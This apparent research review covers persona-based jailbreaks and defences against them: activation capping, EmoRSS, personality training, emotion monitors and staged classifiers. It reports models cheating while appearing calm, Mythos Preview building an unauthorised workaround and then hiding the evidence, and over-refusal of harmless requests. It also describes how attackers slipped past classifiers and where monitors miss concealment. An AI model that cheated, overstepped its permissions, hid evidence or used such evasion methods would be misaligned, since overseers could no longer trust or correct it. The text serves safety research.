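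A character's values probably matter more than its friendliness. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B separately on 95 characters and found that its refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 98.5% to an average of 74.8%. Some of that fall may come from retraining, which can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless. But refusal rates on harmful requests also varied greatly between characters. The rate was 23.5% for the horror-film killer Freddy Krueger, 88.9% for Stephen Hawking and 94.0% for Queen Catherine. In a test with ten characters, a method that kept the model closer to its original behaviour on the riskiest training examples raised the average refusal rate from 73% to 87%, with little effect on the role-playing.

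Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, used a character to strengthen refusals. They invented a kind, polite, honest and empathetic person and trained models on that person's answers to personality and values questionnaires, along with a small number of refusals in the same voice. Most models without earlier safety training were less likely to comply with harmful requests after this than after ordinary training with a similar set of refusals. Models that already had safety training gained little, and some did worse than with the ordinary method.

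Kindness and firm refusal can therefore coexist in one trained persona. But the invented person also had strong moral principles, and the refusals referred to those principles. Training two equally principled characters, one warm and one cold, would show whether warmth strengthens refusals, weakens them or has no effect.

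## Tests of defences

The most heavily tested defence uses separate classifiers to scan the conversation and block dangerous answers, without changing the model's persona. In one trial, testers found one serious way past the classifiers in about 198,000 attempts. However, these classifiers detect only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they do not protect a lonely user whose chatbot encourages them to withdraw from other people. Defences that change the persona or the refusals could cover more kinds of harm, but some let many attacks through, and most make the model worse at some harmless task. Researchers have tested these defences only on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

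### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues' *activation capping* stops a model from moving too far from the Assistant persona. At chosen layers, it measures the activation's position on the Assistant Axis and raises it to a floor *τ* if it is lower:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. If the position is 2 and the floor is 5, the difference is −3, and subtracting −3 times *v* raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the difference is positive, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Ordinary steering would push both activations equally, whereas capping does not change the activations of a model that is already close to the Assistant persona.

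Lu and colleagues tried many settings on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found that they had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. They settled on 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, which reduced harmful answers to their 1,100 persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few settings raised some of them slightly.

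The jailbreaks originally succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so a 60% reduction still leaves a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. The rate could be higher for new jailbreaks, because the researchers chose the settings that worked best against these.

An adaptive user might also look for a role that resembles the Assistant. Capping acts on only one axis, and calm and conscientious characters lie near its Assistant end. The "Calm Authority" persona in *Persona Non Grata* had both traits and still produced many unsafe answers. Capping might barely affect such a persona, though neither study tested the combination. Adding a push towards refusal may help, as it did against a role-play attack in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*.

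### Fiction and emotional support under a cap

People also ask chatbots to play characters for harmless reasons, and capping could interfere with that. When Lu and colleagues capped Qwen in the insider-trading conversation, it still played the information broker, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused. That response is appropriate if the request is real, but it would be a poor one for someone writing a crime novel. The four capability tests did not measure this problem because none of them involved fiction.

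Capping may also alter most role-play, harmful or not, because of where the floor is set. Lu and colleagues put it at the 25th percentile of a large sample of mostly role-play, which they report is also about where the average Assistant reply lies. Since the Assistant lies near one end of the axis, the percentile presumably counts down from that end. If so, about three-quarters of the sample fell below the floor, where capping would change it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) also found that internal features for narrative and features for the Assistant push a model in opposite directions along a similar axis. A model held near the Assistant may therefore lose some of its ability to tell stories. A blind comparison of capped and uncapped fiction by readers could settle whether it does.

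Emotional support also has benefits worth keeping. In *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-playing companions, users' mood scores rose by 0.25 to 0.75 points on average when the companion played a supportive friend or a mentor, regardless of the users' psychological vulnerabilities. Romantic companions had less consistent effects. Lu and colleagues' capped models still offered comfort, and capped Llama recognised a user's suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. Lu and colleagues looked at only a few conversations and don't claim that these replies were the best possible.

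Shifting a model's persona doesn't necessarily make it a good adviser. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports that steering a model away from sycophancy raised its rate of warranted disagreement only from 16% to 20%. Steering it along a direction built from examples of constructive disagreement raised the rate to 39%, but unwarranted disagreement also rose, from 1% to 5%. Capping may likewise prevent the worst replies without leading the model to give good ones.

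### Reversing the effect of distress

EmoRSS, the correction that Miao and colleagues developed, addresses the refusals of harmless requests that distress causes. The team first found the layer where a simple classifier best predicted whether a model would refuse a calmly worded request. A sparse autoencoder broke that layer's activations into features, and the team kept the 32 most closely aligned with refusal. By comparing calm and distressed versions of the same requests, they measured how far distress moved those features on average and turned the result into a vector *v*. EmoRSS subtracts a multiple of this vector once, just before the model writes its first word:

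$$h' = h - \rho\, v$$

With *ρ* set to 1, refusals of harmless requests fell by only 0.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.2 in Qwen3-8B. Miao and colleagues therefore set *ρ* to 20 for Llama and 10 for Qwen in their main results. The 32 features account for 30% of the distress shift along the refusal direction in Llama and 59% in Qwen. With the higher values of *ρ*, EmoRSS therefore pushes both models back along that direction about six times as far as distress had moved them (0.30 × 20 for Llama and 0.59 × 10 for Qwen).

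At that strength it is closer to a general push against refusal than to a reversal of distress. This fits Llama's results, where EmoRSS cut refusals of harmless calm requests from 18.2% to 4.2%, although there was no distress to reverse. But Qwen's refusals of calm requests hardly changed.

The table compares EmoRSS with six existing methods on distressed requests.

| Method | Llama: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answered | Qwen: harmless refused | Qwen: harmful answered |
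|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 0.5% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 15.1% | 2.6% | 41.2% | 0.5% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 26.0% | 3.7% | 11.5% | 2.1% |
| Removing a "false refusal" direction | 13.5% | 1.0% | 15.1% | 3.1% |
| Steering at safety-critical layers (SCANS) | 10.9% | 4.7% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Suppressing refusal words (Self-CD) | 4.7% | 31.8% | 2.6% | 18.2% |
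| Suppressing them adaptively (AdaCD) | 8.3% | 4.7% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| EmoRSS | 7.3% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 2.1% |

Overall, EmoRSS best balances refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. Only Self-CD refused fewer harmless requests, and it also answered many harmful ones. But the result for removing the refusal direction looks wrong. Arditi and colleagues found that this made chat models far more willing to give unsafe answers, whereas here Llama refused more harmless requests and answered few harmful ones. If that method wasn't working as intended, comparing EmoRSS with it means little.

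The figures in the harmless columns come from counting stock refusal phrases, which overstates the gain. By a judge's count, EmoRSS raised the number of replies that answered the question from 98 to 112 out of 128 in Llama and from 110 to 119 in Qwen. But the number of answers that acknowledged the user's feelings fell from 30 to 24 in Llama and from 61 to 49 in Qwen. Qwen's score on a general-knowledge test also fell from 65.0% to 61.5%, though Llama's rose slightly. EmoRSS helped little when the distress was part of the request itself. In those cases, the number of replies that offered comfort without an answer fell only from 34 to 33 in Llama and from 36 to 31 in Qwen.

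With EmoRSS, Qwen answered three more harmful requests, and Miao and colleagues don't claim that the method never reduces safety. According to their analysis, EmoRSS lowers every request's refusal score by the same amount, so it works cleanly only if the harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses all score lower than the harmful ones. Suppose a model refuses anything that scores above 0, and EmoRSS subtracts 2. The model now answers a harmless request at 1 and still refuses a harmful one at 4. But if a user reworded the harmful request so that it scored 1.5, the unmodified model would refuse it and the corrected model would answer. The test contained no jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

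Miao and colleagues tried applying the correction only when the model's first word leaned towards refusal, which would limit the exposure. But in Qwen, the correction triggered on only 17 of the 128 harmless requests, and the refusal rate fell only to 18.2%.

### Training on personality statements

A developer could train a model to be less affected by pressure, rather than correct it while it runs. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, did this with 66 statements from personality questionnaires. The statements describe undesirable traits, such as "I insult people" or "I feel desperate", and the model is trained to reply that it doesn't agree. None of the statements mentions a harmful request.

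The training is adversarial. For each statement, an algorithm searches for the small change *δ* in the model's activations that pushes it hardest towards agreeing. The training then adjusts the model's weights *θ* so that it disagrees anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\; L_\theta\big(f(x)+\delta,\; y\big)$$

Here *f(x)* is the activation for the statement, *y* is the correct reply, *L* measures how far the model is from giving it, and *ε* limits the size of the change.

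This took minutes on a single graphics processor and reduced Qwen3-8B's harmful answers to nearly zero, both on direct requests from HarmBench and under five automated jailbreak methods. Mistral-7B, which has much weaker safety training, improved less. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 79% to 33% on direct requests and from 68–81% to 1–25% under the five jailbreaks. The researchers stopped Mistral's training early and didn't tune it.

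Surprisingly, training a model to disown bad habits also taught it to refuse dangerous requests. One sentence in the training prompt allowed the model to decline questions that conflicted with its values and gave it a stock refusal to use, so the model might just have learned that refusal. When Merzouk and colleagues removed the sentence and trained again, harmful answers to direct requests stayed at 4%, so the sentence was not the cause, at least for requests of that kind.

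Another simple explanation is that the model may partly have learned to open with "I", or to disagree with whatever it receives. In the main version of the training, every correct reply is "I do not agree with this statement", and "I" also opens most of Llama's refusals but few of its compliant answers. Consistent with this explanation, harmful answers still became rare eventually when the researchers reversed the traits, shuffled the replies or used irrelevant traits. A good character can't explain those results, though it may explain why the main version did less damage. At the same level of safety, the main version scored at least 19% higher on a short general-knowledge test than any of the alternatives. Repeating the training with one-word replies such as "False" would show how much the effect depends on opening with "I".

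The main drawback is over-refusal. On 1,000 harmless prompts that sound alarming, Qwen's refusal rate rose from 53% to 66%. Conventional adversarial training on thousands of harmful requests raised it to 99%. The new method is therefore much more selective, but a 13-point rise would annoy many users.

Two of the jailbreak methods used the trained model's internals to adapt their attacks to it. The researchers didn't design an attack around the personality training or separately test emotional personas or long conversations. A user might still get the model to take on a character whose behaviour the 66 statements don't constrain.

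If Sun and colleagues are right that emotion changes refusals through vocabulary, a developer could instead train the model to represent emotional words and refusal words separately in its activations. This idea is untested, and it might not remove the whole effect, since vocabulary may not be the only mechanism.

### Watching for desperation

A developer could also monitor a model's emotion vectors without changing the model. Sofroniew and colleagues propose tracking whether representations of desperation or panic spike during training or use, and checking the model's output more closely when they do. Desperation can arise in many situations, so tracking it might catch problems that a list of forbidden behaviours would miss. It could also catch problems that aren't visible in the text, as when Claude cheated while steered towards "desperate" but still wrote calmly.

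No detection rates are available, and false alarms could be a serious problem because the same vector also responds to desperate people in emails and stories. In a made-up example, 100 of 100,000 sessions involve cheating, and the monitor catches 90 of them but also flags 2% of the rest. It would raise about 2,090 alarms, of which only about 4% would be real. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a second automatic check, but not if it ends the conversation.

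A monitor for desperation would also miss some dangerous behaviour, such as Mythos Preview's destructive actions, which tended to follow positive emotion readings. Peiris argues that emotion probes may not detect strategic concealment at all. Another tool, which translates activations into words, described Mythos Preview's mood as "escalating excitement" while the model built its unauthorised workaround, but the tool's descriptions were purely strategic once the model began hiding the evidence. An emotion monitor might therefore detect the workaround but miss the concealment.

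Peiris suggests running the emotion probes on those episodes, as well as a quicker check that needs no new experiment. The check is to calculate the cosine similarity between the concealment features and the emotion vectors, which would show whether they overlap. Anthropic has reported a similarity of about 0.13 between its "unsafe and risky code" feature and the nearest emotion vectors, all of them unpleasant and intense. The dispute over what emotion vectors represent matters here, because a vector that is only a proxy for the situation will fail whenever it doesn't match the situation.

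Other internal monitors have similar limits. *AgentDecept* (2026) cites evidence that the accuracy of lie detectors varies with the setting and the type of lie, and warns against treating a probe's score as a direct measure of what a model believes.

Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to show emotion may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to mask them. They call this a form of learned deception that could spread to other behaviour. They would prefer models to express such states openly, and they suggest including more examples of resilience and composed empathy in the pretraining data. Their warning is a prediction, but it is consistent with the finding that a model can cheat while appearing composed.

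The personality training may carry this risk, since it teaches a model to deny statements such as "I feel desperate" even while its activations push it towards agreeing. Merzouk and colleagues didn't measure emotion vectors, but researchers could test for the risk by giving the trained model an impossible programming task and checking whether activation of the "desperate" vector stays low or rises while the model sounds calmer.

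### Classifiers outside the persona

Classifiers avoid much of this difficulty because they don't adopt the chatbot's persona. A separate model that checks text for weapons instructions should recognise them whether the chatbot sounds cheerful or frightened.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested several classifier designs at Anthropic. An older design used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through harmless text, or by having the model disguise its answer to look harmless on its own. The team replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates the request and the answer together while the model is still writing the answer.

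Running a large classifier on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so the final system works in two stages. A simple probe first scores the protected model's activations, which takes almost no extra compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the reply.

Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. In the table, an attack counts as serious if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

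| System | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system needs far less computing power than the older one and refuses about one request in 2,000. Whether it is more secure is less certain. If it were as vulnerable as the older design, testers would have expected to find about four serious attacks in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Determined attackers can also do better than the table suggests. Using automated tools and considerable effort, experts outside the paid programme found universal attacks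 on the version with two exchange classifiers.

The final design also depends on the persona more than the older one did. Its first stage is a probe that reads the model's activations, which change when the model's character changes, and exchanges that the probe lets through never reach the separate classifier. The testers were free to use role-play, so their results are somewhat reassuring, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report persona attacks separately. They also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so researchers may be affected more than other users.

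Anthropic uses such classifiers in its products. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on LessWrong, explains that the two are the same model, but Fable has added classifiers. Safeguards can also switch models instead of refusing, as one that Anthropic describes for Claude Fable 5 does by switching to an Opus model when triggered.

Gradual manipulation is harder to catch. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) collected 1,364 adversarial conversations from a student exercise. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, they note that many safety filters label text by the kind of harm it contains. Such labels do little to identify a conversation in which each message looks innocent and the harmful purpose emerges only at the end. This may not matter much when a user wants help with weapons, since an exchange classifier can still block the final answer. But when a chatbot slowly encourages a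 user's delusion or isolation, there may be no single message to block.

A developer could train a classifier to recognise that pattern over many turns. The classifier would need to be far more accurate than the judge model in *DelusionEval* to block replies automatically. Lower accuracy might be enough to flag a conversation for review, as OpenAI's safety tools could have done in Brooks's case.
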